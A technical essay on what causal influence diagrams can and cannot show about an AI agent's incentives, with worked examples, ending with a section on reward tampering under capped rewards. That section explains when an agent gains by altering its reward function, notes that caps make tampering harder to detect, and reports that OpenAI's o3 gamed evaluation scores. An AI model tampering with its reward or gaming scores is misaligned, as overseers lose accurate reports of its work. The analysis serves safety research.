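# Incentives that a causal diagram flags and the specified AI model lacks: worked examples

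## What a causal diagram can and cannot say about an agent's incentives

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem. Its nodes stand for an agent's decisions, the quantities the agent tries to maximise and other relevant factors, and its arrows show which of these could influence which. The older, non-causal version came from decision analysis, where it helped people make better choices. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead used the diagrams to predict the behaviour of machine-learning systems trained to maximise an objective. The hope is that, before anyone knows the numbers, a designer can tell from the diagram alone whether a system might gain by, for example, manipulating its users or taking an applicant's race into account.

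Some arrangements of arrows in a causal diagram rule out an incentive whatever numbers the model uses. Others leave the incentive possible, and whether the agent has it then depends on those numbers.

Each night, a greenhouse controller sets the heater to low or high (the decision D). The setting affects the temperature (X), and a program reads the temperature and computes the controller's reward (the utility U). The diagram is a chain, D → X → U. A standard graphical rule flags X, meaning that the controller may have an incentive to control the temperature. Now suppose that the program returns a reward of 10 whatever the temperature is. (This figure and all the numbers in the greenhouse and lecture examples below are illustrative.) The low setting, the high setting and a coin toss between them all yield 10, so the controller has no reason to prefer one temperature to another and lacks the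 incentive that the rule flagged.

The rule is still correct, because the same diagram also fits a controller that does have an incentive to control the temperature. This is the case if the high setting gives 18 degrees and the low setting 15, and the program awards 10 at 18 degrees and 6 at 15.

### The diagram and the specified model

The diagram is a directed graph without loops. An arrow into a utility node or a chance node (any variable that is neither a decision nor a utility) shows a possible causal influence. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent sees the variable at the arrow's tail before it decides. These variables are the agent's observations, and their values on a given occasion make up the decision context. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. The definitions below are for diagrams with a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy for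 a longer task.

A diagram doesn't show how strongly or in which direction one variable affects another, or even whether it does. A specified model adds this information. It gives every variable a finite set of possible values, and it gives every variable except the decision a function that computes its value from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and its own noise term. The noise terms are independent of one another, and the model specifies their probability distribution. Such a model is called a structural causal influence model. Because all the randomness is in the noise terms, one can hold them fixed, change a single thing, and work out what would have happened in exactly the same circumstances, as the definition of a control incentive requires.

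A policy gives the decision its function, which the model leaves unspecified. It is a rule, possibly randomised, that takes the observations and returns a decision. An optimal policy maximises expected total utility in the specified model. More than one policy can be optimal, and in the flat-pay greenhouse every policy is. Such ties matter because two of the three incentive definitions quantify over all optimal policies.

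### Three incentives, defined on the model

An observation is *material* if the agent does worse without it. Write V\*(M) for the best expected utility that any policy achieves in model M. Then the observation X is material when

V\*(M with the arrow X → D removed) < V\*(M).

There is a *response incentive* on a variable X if every optimal policy responds to X, so a single optimal policy that does not respond to X rules it out. A policy responds to X if, with the noise terms fixed at some setting, forcing X to some other value and carrying the effects through the model changes the decision. The agent need not observe X directly.

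The third notion, the *instrumental control incentive*, covers what the agent might want to influence. It is defined using a nested counterfactual. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. The choice affects test scores both directly and through attendance. Suppose that attendance is 80 percent if the lecture stays offline and 50 percent if it goes online, and that the average score is 40, plus half the attendance figure, plus 10 if the lecture is online. The average score is then 40 + 40 = 80 offline and 40 + 25 + 10 = 75 online, so the lecturer keeps the lecture offline.

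If the lecture stays offline but attendance is what it would have been online, the score is 40 + 25 = 65. This nested counterfactual score differs from the 75 for going online because only the effect that runs through attendance has changed. It also differs from the 80 the lecturer actually gets, and this second difference is why there is a control incentive on attendance.

In symbols, let X_d be the value X would take under decision d, and let U with subscript X_d be the utility that results when X takes that value while the agent's actual decision stands. There is an instrumental control incentive on X in decision context c if, for all optimal policies,

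E[U_{X_d} | c] ≠ E[U | c].

The formula, as *Agent Incentives* prints it, leaves open where d comes from. Carey and colleagues spell it out in their earlier version: for every optimal policy there is a context of positive probability, and some alternative decision d, for which the two sides differ. (They let the context vary with the policy, where the later paper fixes it first. With a single decision this comes to the same thing, since one can assemble an optimal policy context by context.)

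An instrumental control incentive on X means that the decision's influence through X changes utility, whether the agent gains or loses by it. The sign in the formula is therefore "not equal", which is easy to misread as "less than". Suppose the bonus for an online lecture rises from 10 to 30. Going online now yields 95 and is the better choice. If attendance were what it would have been offline, the score would be 40 + 40 + 30 = 110. The two scores differ, so there is a control incentive on attendance, even though the best policy reduces attendance and the lecturer would prefer that it didn't.

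### The graphical rules

Each of the three definitions has a matching rule that looks only at the arrows. The rule for control incentives is the simplest. The diagram flags X if some directed path, following the arrows, runs from the decision through X to a utility node:

D ⇢ X ⇢ U.

The other two rules depend on whether one variable could carry information about another, given what the agent already knows. The standard way to test this from a graph is called d-separation. It checks every path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Where a path runs through a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), knowing B blocks it. Where two arrows meet head to head (A → B ← C), the path is blocked unless B or something downstream of B is known. For example, a burglar and an earthquake can each set off an alarm but are otherwise unrelated. Once we know the alarm has rung, news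 of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked, and they are then independent, given what is known, in every model with that graph.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the test with a fitness app. The app recommends a calorie intake, and the user's fitness depends on that intake and on how active the user is. The app has no access to activity itself, only to a step count, which depends on activity, and an estimate of walking distance, which another program calculates from the step count alone. The path from the distance estimate to fitness goes back through the step count, which the app already has, so the path is blocked and the estimate adds no useful information. The path from the step count to fitness goes back through activity, which the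 app does not have, so that path stays open.

So the rule for material observations reads as follows. Let U_D stand for the utility nodes downstream of the decision. The diagram flags the observation X as possibly material unless

X ⊥ U_D | D and the other observations,

where ⊥ means "is d-separated from" and the bar means "given". Observations that pass this test for uselessness are called nonrequisite. In the fitness app the distance estimate is nonrequisite and the step count is not.

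The rule for response incentives uses the diagram's minimal reduction, which is the diagram without the arrows into the decision from nonrequisite observations. The rule flags X if the minimal reduction has a directed path X ⇢ D. In the fitness app example, it flags the step count. It also flags the user's activity, which the app does not observe but which affects the decision through the step count. It does not flag the distance estimate, because the reduction removes its only path to the decision.

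### What a flag proves

A specified model either *has* an incentive or lacks it. A diagram *admits* an incentive if at least one specified model with that diagram has it. The graphical rules flag the incentives that a diagram admits.

The literature sometimes blurs the difference between an incentive that a diagram admits and one that a particular agent has. In their example of a content recommender, Everitt and colleagues show that the diagram admits a control incentive on users' opinions, and a few lines later write that the opinions have one. The slip is small and natural, but no theorem in the paper justifies moving from the claim that some recommender with this structure has the incentive to the claim that this recommender does.

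The theorems establish that each rule is sound and complete, as Carey (2024) defines these terms in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. A rule is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive, every model with that diagram lacks the incentive. It is complete if it rules out the incentive whenever the diagram alone could justify doing so. Completeness therefore means that whenever a rule flags an incentive, at least one model with that diagram has it.

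Soundness is the useful half, and its proof for control incentives is short. If no directed path runs from D through X to a utility node, then either D cannot reach X, so X has the same value under any decision, or X cannot reach utility, so changing X does not change utility. In both cases the nested counterfactual equals the actual utility for every setting of the noise, whatever the functions and probabilities. A designer who can show that the path is missing therefore has a guarantee that the agent has no control incentive on X, and this remains true as the agent becomes more capable.

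Proving completeness takes only an example, and Everitt and colleagues use a simple one. In any diagram with a directed path from a decision D through X to a utility node U, let D be 0 or 1, let each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set every other variable to 0. Then U = D, and the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under the decision 0, the variables after X would copy that 0 down to U, and utility would be 0. Because changing X in this way changes the utility, this model has a control incentive on X.

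A control flag means only that the incentive exists under some functions that fit the diagram. The proof uses functions constructed for this purpose, in which each variable copies the one before it. It does not establish how likely such functions are or whether they resemble any real system. In the greenhouse example, the temperature copies the heater setting, and the reward program pays out an amount equal to the temperature. The proof does not cover the flat-pay program, which has the same diagram.

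The completeness proof for the other two rules uses the same idea but is longer, because a path can wind and pass through points where arrows meet head to head. The proof uses a model in which a random sign, +1 or −1, is hidden at one end of the path, utility is the sign multiplied by the decision, and the agent's observations jointly reveal the sign. Any optimal policy then has to use the flagged observation. The model is needed because an open path shows only that utility *may depend* on the observation, not that the observation is useful to the agent. According to the authors, Nielsen and Jensen's 1999 attempt at the proof fell short at this point.

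An agent tampers with its reward when it interferes with the process that computes it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) state that a diagram can show that an instrumental goal is absent but never that it is present, because a variable's probabilities may be the same whatever value one of its parents takes. The flat-pay greenhouse is an example of this. Their reason is correct, but it is only one of several, and the others are discussed below. Carey agrees that a diagram can only rule incentives out, and adds that, when he wrote, nobody had established how often a flagged incentive is actually present.

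### Checking a specified model

Once the functions and probabilities are known, we can calculate whether the agent has the incentive instead of relying on the diagram. The calculation follows the definitions step by step, in the same way for every case.

1. Find every optimal policy. With one decision this means working out, for each context that can occur, the expected utility of each possible decision, and keeping all the decisions that tie for best. Any rule that picks among these, or randomises among them, is optimal.
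2. For a control incentive, take an optimal policy, a context and an alternative decision d. Leave the actual decision alone, give X the value it would have had under d, and recompute expected utility. For a material observation, delete its arrow into the decision and solve the problem again. For a response incentive, force X to another value, carry the change forward to the observations, and see whether the decision moves.
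3. Compare the result with the original. A control or response incentive is present only if the difference shows up for every optimal policy. An observation is material if the best attainable utility has dropped.

One optimal policy that shows no difference is enough to prove that a control or response incentive is absent. Because several policies can tie for optimal, proving that the incentive is present requires checking all of them, which a solver that prints only one has not done.

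The smallest case of the completeness construction shows how the procedure applies to an observation. A variable S is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent sees S and then chooses D, also +1 or −1, and its utility is U = S × D. The only optimal policy is to match S, which gives a utility of 1 every time. Without seeing S, the agent would average 0 whichever value it chose. The observation is therefore material, and because matching is the only optimal policy, there is also a response incentive on S.

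If utility is instead the sum U = S + D, the diagram is unchanged and still flags S. The best choice is D = +1 whatever S is, and it gives an average utility of 1 whether or not the agent observes S. S is therefore immaterial, and the only optimal policy does not respond to it. S still affects utility, which under this policy is 2 when S is +1 and 0 when S is −1.

PyCID is a Python package for causal influence diagrams, and the product example comes from its documentation. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes functions that apply the graphical rules for all three incentives, solve for an optimal policy, and compute expected utility under an intervention. For observations, the package checks whether the diagram admits value of information and also computes the numerical value in a specified model, which by the arithmetic above is 1 for the product and 0 for the sum. For response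 and control incentives, it offers only the graphical check. Fox and colleagues listed the numerical versions as future extensions, and the Causal Incentives project's documentation for version 0.8.2 does not mention nested counterfactuals.

A user can often work around this gap. If the context and the decision fully determine X, then "X as it would be under d" is a number. The user can set X to that number and use the package to compute expected utility, keeping the optimal policy in place. If X has some randomness of its own, the calculation must use the same noise for both the actual and the alternative decision, and is safer to do by hand.

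### Two ways of drawing the arrows

It may seem that the greenhouse flag is empty only because someone drew a needless arrow from temperature to reward, when the reward program doesn't use the temperature.

The answer depends on which of two conventions in the literature is used. *Agent Incentives* starts with the diagram. Each variable's function takes all the variable's parents as inputs but may ignore any of them, so an arrow means "could influence". The flat-pay program is therefore a valid model of D → X → U, even though it doesn't use the arrow from X to U. Carey's 2024 thesis starts with the model and draws an arrow into a chance or utility node only from variables that the node's function depends on. The flat-pay greenhouse then has no arrow from X to U, which breaks the path from D through X to U, so the rule correctly indicates no control incentive.

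The second convention is tidier, but it does not come free. To draw the diagram one must already know the functions well enough to say which inputs they use, and the appeal of the diagrams was that one could draw them before knowing that. A designer who knows only that the reward program reads the temperature has to draw the arrow. (Read strictly, the second convention also disturbs the copying construction, because variables that merely copy their predecessor ignore their other parents, and the model would then have a sparser diagram than the one it was built for. The repair is easy: let each variable depend on its remaining parents with some very small probability. The gap between 1 and 0 shrinks a little and survives.)

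The second convention cannot remove every empty flag. The sum U = S + D already shows this for observations, since utility there depends on both its parents. For control, suppose the reward in the greenhouse example does depend on the temperature. The reward is 10 unless the crop freezes, in which case it is 0. On one night in ten the power fails and the crop freezes under either heater setting. On the other nights the low setting gives 15 degrees and the high setting 18. The setting affects the temperature and the temperature affects the reward, so both arrows represent real dependence. But the setting only moves the temperature between 15 and 18 degrees, which give the same reward. Every policy therefore earns 9 on average, and the average would still be 9 if the temperature were changed to what the other setting would have produced. The diagram flags temperature under either convention,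 although the controller has no incentive to control it.

A response incentive flagged by the diagram can also be absent because two effects cancel. Suppose an agent receives a one-digit message, 0 or 1, enciphered with a random one-digit key. A key of 0 leaves the digit unchanged, and a key of 1 flips it. The agent sees the key and the enciphered digit, and it earns 1 if it acts on the original message. Without the key it can only guess, so the key is material. If the key is forced to its other value, the enciphered digit flips too. The agent deciphers it with the new key, recovers the same message and makes the same decision. Under the only optimal policy, then, the decision does not respond to the key. The diagram flags a response incentive on the key, and every arrow in it is in use, but the key's direct effect on the decision exactly cancels its effect through the enciphered digit. An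 observation can therefore be material without carrying a response incentive, so checking for one does not settle the other.

The problem in these cases comes from how the functions combine, which arrows cannot show under any rule for drawing them. Arrows also cannot show context-specific independence, where one variable affects another only for some values of a third.

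## Arrows that matter only in some contexts

Suppose the reward program in the greenhouse first checks whether there is a crop inside. If there is, it pays the controller for keeping the right temperature. If the greenhouse is empty, heating only wastes money, so the program ignores the temperature and pays for saving electricity. With illustrative numbers, the rule is:

- Crop in the greenhouse: read the thermometer.
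  - 18 degrees: pay 10.
  - Any other temperature: pay 6.
- Greenhouse empty: read the electricity meter.
  - Low use: pay 8.
  - High use: pay 5.

This utility function is a tree. A full table would need eight rows, one for each combination of crop, temperature and electricity use, if "any other temperature" counts as one value. The tree needs four entries, because each branch tests only the variable that matters there.

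The reward here has a context-specific independence from the temperature. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (1996), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, defined the idea for diagrams made up of chance variables alone. A context c is an assignment of values to some set of variables C. Then X is independent of Y in the context c, given Z, if

P(X | Y, Z, c) = P(X | Z, c)

for all values of Y and Z that can occur together with c. Ordinary conditional independence requires the equation to hold for every value of C, and context-specific independence requires it for one. In the greenhouse, X is the reward, Y the temperature, Z the meter reading and c the fact that the greenhouse is empty. Anyone who knows that the greenhouse is empty and what the meter reads can't predict the reward any better by also learning the temperature.

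Such cases are common in engineering, where people often build systems to insulate one thing from another. *Exploiting Contextual Independence In Probabilistic Inference* (Poole and Zhang, 2003) gives the example of central air conditioning. The indoor temperature depends on the thermostat rather than the weather when the system is on, and on the weather rather than the thermostat when it is off.

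A single diagram can't show independence that holds only in some contexts, because it has one set of arrows for all contexts and can express independence only by leaving an arrow out. Leaving out the arrow from temperature to reward would mean that the reward program never uses the temperature. The program does use it when there is a crop, so the arrow has to stay under either of the two conventions for drawing arrows. The heater setting affects both the temperature and the electricity use, and both have arrows into the reward, so the control rule flags both on every night of the year.

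### The combination lock

Carey gives an example in which the context comes from the agent's own earlier choice. A lock opens on the combination 9, 9. The agent makes two decisions, each setting one digit from 0 to 9. Its utility is 1 if both digits are right and 0 otherwise. A path runs from the second decision through the second digit to utility, so the control rule flags the second digit.

If the first digit is at 9, the best second decision is also 9, and utility is 1. If the second digit instead took the value that another decision would give it, say 3, utility would be 0. Because utility would change, there is a control incentive on the second digit. If the first digit is at 8, the lock stays shut and utility is 0 for all ten second decisions. Giving the second digit its value under another decision then makes no difference to utility, so there is no control incentive on it, even though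 the diagram is the same.

The utility function can be written as a tree that starts by testing the first digit. Nine of the ten branches end there with a utility of 0, and only the branch for 9 tests the second digit. The tree has 19 leaves, compared with 100 rows in the full table.

When there is more than one decision, "the agent has a control incentive" is ambiguous, because whether the incentive exists at one decision can depend on the policy at the others. Carey fixes the policy at every other decision, which turns those decisions into ordinary chance nodes, and then applies the single-decision definition. Each incentive then has four versions, since it can hold for all policies, at least one policy, all optimal policies, or at least one optimal policy. In the lock, the incentive on the second digit holds for all optimal policies, because they all set the first digit to 9, but not for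 all policies, because some set it to 8.

Carey proves that the single-decision rules can still rule out an incentive here. If a rule flags no incentive at a decision when the other decisions are treated as chance nodes, none of the four versions is present. But a flag shows even less than before, only that the incentive exists for some functions combined with some policy at the other decisions, and that policy may be a bad one.

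### When the agent sees the context before deciding

If the agent observes the context, the repair is simple. We fix the observed variables at the values the agent sees and delete every arrow that the receiving function doesn't use at those values. Then we apply the control rule to the remaining diagram.

Suppose the greenhouse controller can see whether there is a crop. The high setting gives 18 degrees and high electricity use, while the low setting gives 15 degrees and low use. On a night when the greenhouse is empty, the reward program doesn't use the temperature, so the arrow from temperature to reward is removed. This leaves no path from the heater setting through the temperature to the reward, and the rule correctly indicates no control incentive on temperature. The best setting is low, which gives a reward of 8, and the reward would still be 8 if the temperature were 18. On a night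 with a crop, the arrow from the meter is removed instead, and the incentive on temperature is real because the high setting gives a reward of 10 but would give only 6 if the temperature were 15.

The repair is sound because the decision can't change the context. The agent sees the context before it decides, so arrows run from the context variables into the decision. The diagram has no loops, so neither the decision nor any variable X downstream of it can affect the context. When we give X the value it would have had under another decision, the context therefore stays the same, every function still uses the same observed values, and the deleted arrows still have no effect. If no path from the decision through X to utility remains after the deletions, the nested counterfactual equals the actual utility for every setting of the noise that fits the context.

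The agent does have to observe the context. Suppose there is a crop on half the nights and the controller can't tell which. The high setting then scores 7.5 on average (10 with a crop, 5 without) and the low setting 7 (6 and 8), so the controller chooses high. If the temperature were 15 despite that choice, the average would fall to 5.5. The controller has a control incentive on temperature every night, even when the greenhouse is empty, because it has to account for both cases when it chooses.

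Boutilier and colleagues find context-specific independences in a network the same way, by deleting arrows and then applying d-separation. When a function is represented as a tree, they also give a quick way to find the arrows to delete: a variable's arrow can be deleted if the variable appears on no branch compatible with the context. If the variable does appear, it matters for some numbers at the leaves, though perhaps not for the actual ones, so the method, like the incentive rules, can only rule things out. For instance, if the reward for low electricity use in an empty greenhouse is raised from 8 to 10, then the reward is 10 with or without a crop whenever the temperature is 18 and electricity use is low. The crop is irrelevant in that context, but the quick method keeps its arrow because every branch begins by testing for a crop.

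Their definition needs to be stricter to work for control incentives. It compares probabilities, whereas a nested counterfactual compares outcomes with the noise held fixed. Suppose a decision D is 0 or 1, and W equals D if a fair coin lands tails and the opposite of D if it lands heads. W is then 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever D is, so the arrow from D to W is idle by the probabilistic definition. Now let X and M both copy W, and let utility be 1 if X and M agree, which they always do. If X instead took the value it would have had under the other decision, with the coin unchanged, it would disagree with M and utility would be 0. There is therefore a control incentive on X, and deleting the arrow from D to W would hide it. The example is contrived, but it fits the definition. An arrow is safe to delete only if, for every setting of the noise, the receiving function's output does not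 depend on that input. For functions without noise, like the reward program, the two conditions are equivalent.

Deleting whole arrows can also be too coarse. In the earlier greenhouse example with the freezing crop, the arrow from temperature to reward stays, even though the heater only moves the temperature within a range where the reward is the same. *Learning and interpreting asymmetry-labeled DAGs* (2023) describes partial conditional independence, a finer notion that fits this case, since it means that a variable makes no difference within some subset of its values.

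### When the decision creates the context

In the lock example, the repair works for the second decision taken by itself. If the agent sees that the first digit is 8, that digit is an observed context, and we can delete the arrow from the second digit to utility.

Fixing a variable's value and deleting the arrows that don't matter at that value fails if we treat the agent's whole plan as one decision that picks both digits, because the first digit is then a result of the decision. Fixing the first digit at 8 and deleting the arrow would suggest that the agent has no control incentive on the second digit. But the agent's only optimal plan is (9, 9), and under that plan the second digit matters. Fixing the first digit at 9 would have given the right answer, but we would need to solve the agent's problem first to know that 9 is the right value.

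A tie between optimal plans can remove a control incentive. Suppose we vary Carey's example so that the lock's owner pays 1 to anyone who sets the first digit to 0, whatever the second digit is. Then (9, 9) and all ten plans that begin with 0 are optimal. Changing the second digit lowers utility from 1 to 0 under (9, 9) but makes no difference under (0, 0). That tie rules out the control incentive, and anyone who checked only (9, 9) would wrongly report it. If the owner pays 0.9 instead, (9, 9) is the only optimal plan and the incentive returns.

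So when the decision affects the context, no single reduced diagram will do. An analyst has to check each optimal policy in the contexts it brings about and delete only the arrows that are unused there. Even this works only if the variable in question does not influence the context. Otherwise, changing its value may bring a deleted arrow back into use.

### Response incentives across contexts

Carey defines control incentives separately for each decision context, so the greenhouse controller can have one on temperature tonight but not tomorrow, when the greenhouse is empty. A response incentive exists if the decision changes in even one circumstance, so an independence that holds in one context may not remove it.

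Suppose the controller also sees whether the night is cold or mild. Only the high setting reaches 18 degrees on a cold night, while on a mild night the low setting is enough and the high one overheats the greenhouse. The controller chooses low whenever the greenhouse is empty, but when there is a crop it has to choose high on cold nights and low on mild ones. Even if there is a crop on only one night in ten, every optimal policy responds to the weather on those nights, so the controller still has the full response incentive.

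The value of observing the weather does shrink. If half the nights are cold, the controller without this observation averages 8 on nights with a crop, whichever setting it picks, and also gets 8 on the other nights. With the observation, it gets 10 on nights with a crop, which raises its overall average from 8 to 8.2, so the observation is material but worth only 0.2.

Working through the contexts one at a time can miss a response incentive. In the original version, the controller chooses high when there is a crop and low when there isn't, so its decision responds to the crop. But the crop is fixed within each context, so no reduced diagram shows this response. The same can happen with a variable that influences the context. Ruling out a response incentive therefore requires showing both that the variable is useless in every context and that changing it wouldn't move the agent into a context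 where it decides differently.

### Games and trees

A similar gap exists in game theory. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, ask when one player needs to know another's decision rule to choose well. Their graphical test adds a parent to the other player's decision to represent that player's rule, then uses d-separation to check whether this parent could carry information about the first player's utility, given what the first player observes and does. They point out that a positive result doesn't imply dependence in every game with that diagram, since the payoffs may cancel the influence. The earlier utilities, S × D and S + D, are an example. If another player picks S and the agent can't see it, that player's rule matters to the agent's choice under the product but not under the sum. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning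 about Causality in Games*, build this into their definition, under which one rule is strategically relevant to another if it matters for some choice of probabilities and payoffs.

Trees can show what a fixed diagram leaves out, because each course of events has its own branch. In a probability tree, the branches at each node show what might happen next. A game tree adds nodes at which players choose. A tree for the lock can stop after a wrong first digit. Trees also suit cases where A depends on B in some circumstances and B depends on A in others. Hammond and colleagues note that diagrams handle these cases less naturally. But a tree can be exponentially larger than a diagram of the same game. As a compromise, Koller and Milch hoped to add context-specific structure to their diagrams, and *A New Method for tackling Asymmetric Decision Problems* (Thwaites, 2015) uses chain event graphs,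 whose shape shows such asymmetries. That paper is about solving decision problems, not reading incentives off them.

Carey suggests that it may be possible to devise graphical incentive criteria for probability trees and game trees. *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees* (Genewein, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) provides some of the groundwork with methods for answering causal questions in probability trees, which Hammond and colleagues extend to game trees. One difficulty is that control incentives depend on counterfactuals, and Hammond and colleagues find that the answer to a counterfactual question can depend on which tree one draws, even when the trees give the same probabilities under every strategy. Their remedy is to put all the randomness into chance nodes at the top of the tree, much as a specified model puts it into noise terms. Even then, a criterion based only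 on the tree's shape, not its payoffs, could prove that an incentive is absent but not that one is present. But it would do so branch by branch, so it could show that there is no incentive on the second digit of the lock after an 8.

Nobody appears to have published such a criterion since Carey's thesis, and later work has continued to use ordinary diagrams. For example, *MONA* (2025) proposes training an agent to maximise only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval of each step. It applies the directed-path rule to show that the agent has no control incentive on later states and rewards, which the rule can prove. The same theorem states that the agent has a control incentive on the current state, but the proof shows only that the diagram admits one.

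## Reward tampering under particular reward functions

The greenhouse controller can change the temperature but not the program that computes its reward from the temperature. A more capable agent might be able to change the program too. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that broadly acting agents could tamper with how their reward is implemented and assign themselves high reward "by fiat", as when a board-game player interferes with the sensor that counts the score. A causal diagram shows this possibility as a path from the agent's action through the reward function to the reward, so the control rule flags the reward function. Whether the agent benefits from tampering depends on what the reward function rewards.

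### Rocks and diamonds

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there but no rocks. At each time step the agent earns

reward = diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area + rock setting × rocks in the goal area,

where each setting is +1 or −1. The settings are themselves squares on the grid, and a setting flips when the agent stands on its square. Another square represents the user. When the agent visits it, the diamond setting becomes +1 and the rock setting −1, as the designers intended. At the start the settings wrongly reward rocks instead of diamonds, so an honest agent would pass the user first and then fetch diamonds.

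The two settings make up the implemented reward function. Under the paper's definition, the agent tampers with this function if it influences the settings by walking around the user or by stepping on the settings' squares.

In the diagram, the first action A₁ can affect the next reward R₂ in two ways. The path A₁ → S₂ → R₂ runs through the positions of the rocks and diamonds (S₂), which is how the designers want the agent to earn its reward. The path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ runs through the settings (Θ₂). The control rule flags both the positions and the settings. Everitt and colleagues conclude from the diagram only that a standard agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper. They can say more about the gridworld itself, where the agent does have the flagged incentive, since an optimal agent changes both settings to +1 and then collects rocks as well as diamonds.

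They also point out that an ordinary model of the environment isn't enough to identify tampering. Someone has to label certain squares as the reward function and state how the agent is meant to treat them. Without those labels, the settings are only squares that increase the agent's reward when it steps on them. We can calculate whether the agent has an incentive to do so, but whether the result counts as tampering depends on what the designers intended.

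### Changing what the agent earns

A version with one decision can show what the incentive depends on. The numbers from here on are illustrative, and to simplify the arithmetic, the settings start at their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent either works honestly or tampers. If it works honestly, it leaves the settings alone and delivers one diamond, for a reward of 1. If it tampers, it flips the rock setting to +1 and delivers a diamond and a rock, for a reward of 2. Tampering is therefore the only optimal policy.

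To check for a control incentive on the rock setting, we keep the tamperer's deliveries but give the setting the value it would have had if the agent had worked honestly. The rock now subtracts 1 from the reward, which becomes 1 − 1 = 0. Since this differs from the tamperer's original reward of 2, the incentive is present.

The table compares this case with three others that have the same diagram. The second and third rows change only the reward function. The fourth keeps the third row's cap and makes deliveries unreliable.

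| Case | Honest work pays | Tampering pays | Tamperer's deliveries under the honest setting | Control incentive on the rock setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1 | 2 | 0 | Present |
| Flat reward of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Absent |
| Original reward, capped at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Absent |
| Capped at 1, each delivery fails 10% of the time | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0 | Present |

The flat reward works like the flat pay in the greenhouse example. It removes the agent's incentive to control the settings, but also its incentive to control the deliveries, so the agent has no reason to do its task. Doing nothing earns as much reward as fetching diamonds.

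A program could instead ignore only the settings and keep rewarding diamonds. But then the settings would no longer be the implemented reward function, which amounts to removing the path from the diagram. Some redesigns in which the agent evaluates its plans with its current reward function also remove this path.

### Capped rewards

A cap looks more promising because the agent still has to deliver something to get a reward. Capping the reward at 1 leaves the honest policy's reward at 1 and reduces the tampering policy's from 2 to 1, so both policies are optimal. Under the honest policy there is no rock in the goal area, so the rock setting is multiplied by zero and the reward is 1 whatever the setting. One optimal policy under which the setting makes no difference is enough to rule out a control incentive as Everitt and colleagues define it, even though the reward would depend on the setting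 under the tampering policy (0 against 1).

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the agent has no incentive to avoid tampering either. A training process that reinforces whatever earns full reward would reinforce tampering as readily as honest work. A small penalty for tampering breaks the tie. In the gridworld, the agent has to walk to a square to change a setting. If that detour reduces the reward by 0.05, tampering earns 0.95 and honest work becomes the only optimal policy.

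The cap also has to be low enough. If it is 1.5, honest work yields a reward of 1 but tampering yields 1.5, so the agent again has an incentive to tamper. The designer therefore has to know in advance how much reward an honest agent can get, which is easy with one diamond and much harder with an open-ended task.

Another drawback of a cap is that it makes tampering harder to detect. Under the original reward function, a reward of 2 reveals tampering, since honest work can't earn that much. Under the cap, both policies produce the same record. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same difficulty in practice. METR, which evaluates AI models, was looking for cases in which OpenAI's o3 model had gamed its scores. On one set of tasks, its staff could start from runs with unusually high scores. On another set, all scores were capped at 1, so they had a second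 model read o3's output and report suspected attempts to game the score.

### When honest work can fail

Now suppose that each delivery fails independently 10 percent of the time. The honest agent has one diamond to deliver, so its average reward is 0.9. The tamperer gets the full reward if either the diamond or the rock arrives. Both deliveries fail only 1 percent of the time, so its average reward is 0.99.

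Tampering is again the only optimal policy. If the rock setting were −1 despite the tampering, the diamond would add 0.9 on average and the rock would take 0.9 away, leaving 0. The incentive has returned, although the cap hasn't changed. Tampering now gives the agent a better chance of the same reward rather than a larger reward.

The failure rate doesn't have to be 10 percent. If each delivery fails with probability f, honest work pays 1 − f and tampering pays 1 − f², a difference of

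f(1 − f).

This gain is positive for every f between 0 and 1, so under this cap the incentive disappears only if deliveries always succeed or always fail. The size of the gain still matters if tampering carries a penalty. Suppose it requires a detour with a penalty of 0.05. With a failure rate of 1 percent, the gain is about 0.01, so the agent does better by working honestly. With a failure rate of 10 percent, the gain is 0.09, so the agent tampers despite the detour.

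Giving the honest agent a spare diamond does not remove the advantage of tampering. Honest work then also yields 0.99, but a tamperer who delivers both diamonds and the rock gets 0.999. As long as the agent might otherwise miss the reward, another way of getting it raises the expected reward.

The arithmetic suggests that a capped reward gives an agent most reason to cheat when honest work is likely to fail and cheating isn't. There is some evidence that trained models behave similarly. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview of several groups' tests, Rogero (2026) reports that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck, and that some models that don't cheat on standard tasks may do so on harder versions. These findings fit the explanation but don't establish it, since hard tasks also differ from easy ones in other ways.

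### Reasons to change a reward function and reasons to protect it

In a footnote, Everitt and colleagues allow one exception to their claim about tampering. They write that the agent lacks an instrumental goal to tamper with the implemented reward function if that function already gives maximal reward in every state. The flat reward is similar, but it gives the same amount under every setting, whereas in the footnote's case a replacement function might give less than the current one.

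Suppose the maximum reward is 2 and the current function gives 2 in every state. The agent can leave the function alone or replace it with the ordinary one, which gives 1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock. Either way, it delivers one diamond. Its reward is 2 if it leaves the function alone and 1 if it replaces it, so the only optimal policy is to leave it alone. If the policy stays the same but the function takes the form it would have had under the other decision, the reward falls from 2 to 1. Because utility changes, the formal definition implies a control incentive on the reward function, even though the footnote exempts this case.

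The two verdicts rest on different concepts. The paper on tampering informally explains an instrumental goal as a goal to cause an event that the agent is able to cause and that increases its reward. Replacing the function would reduce the reward, so the agent has no instrumental goal to replace it. The formal control incentive is broader. Carey and colleagues describe it as a case where the agent can benefit from controlling a variable or would lose utility if it lost that control. An agent that already has the maximal function meets the second condition, so it has a reason to protect the function but not to change it.

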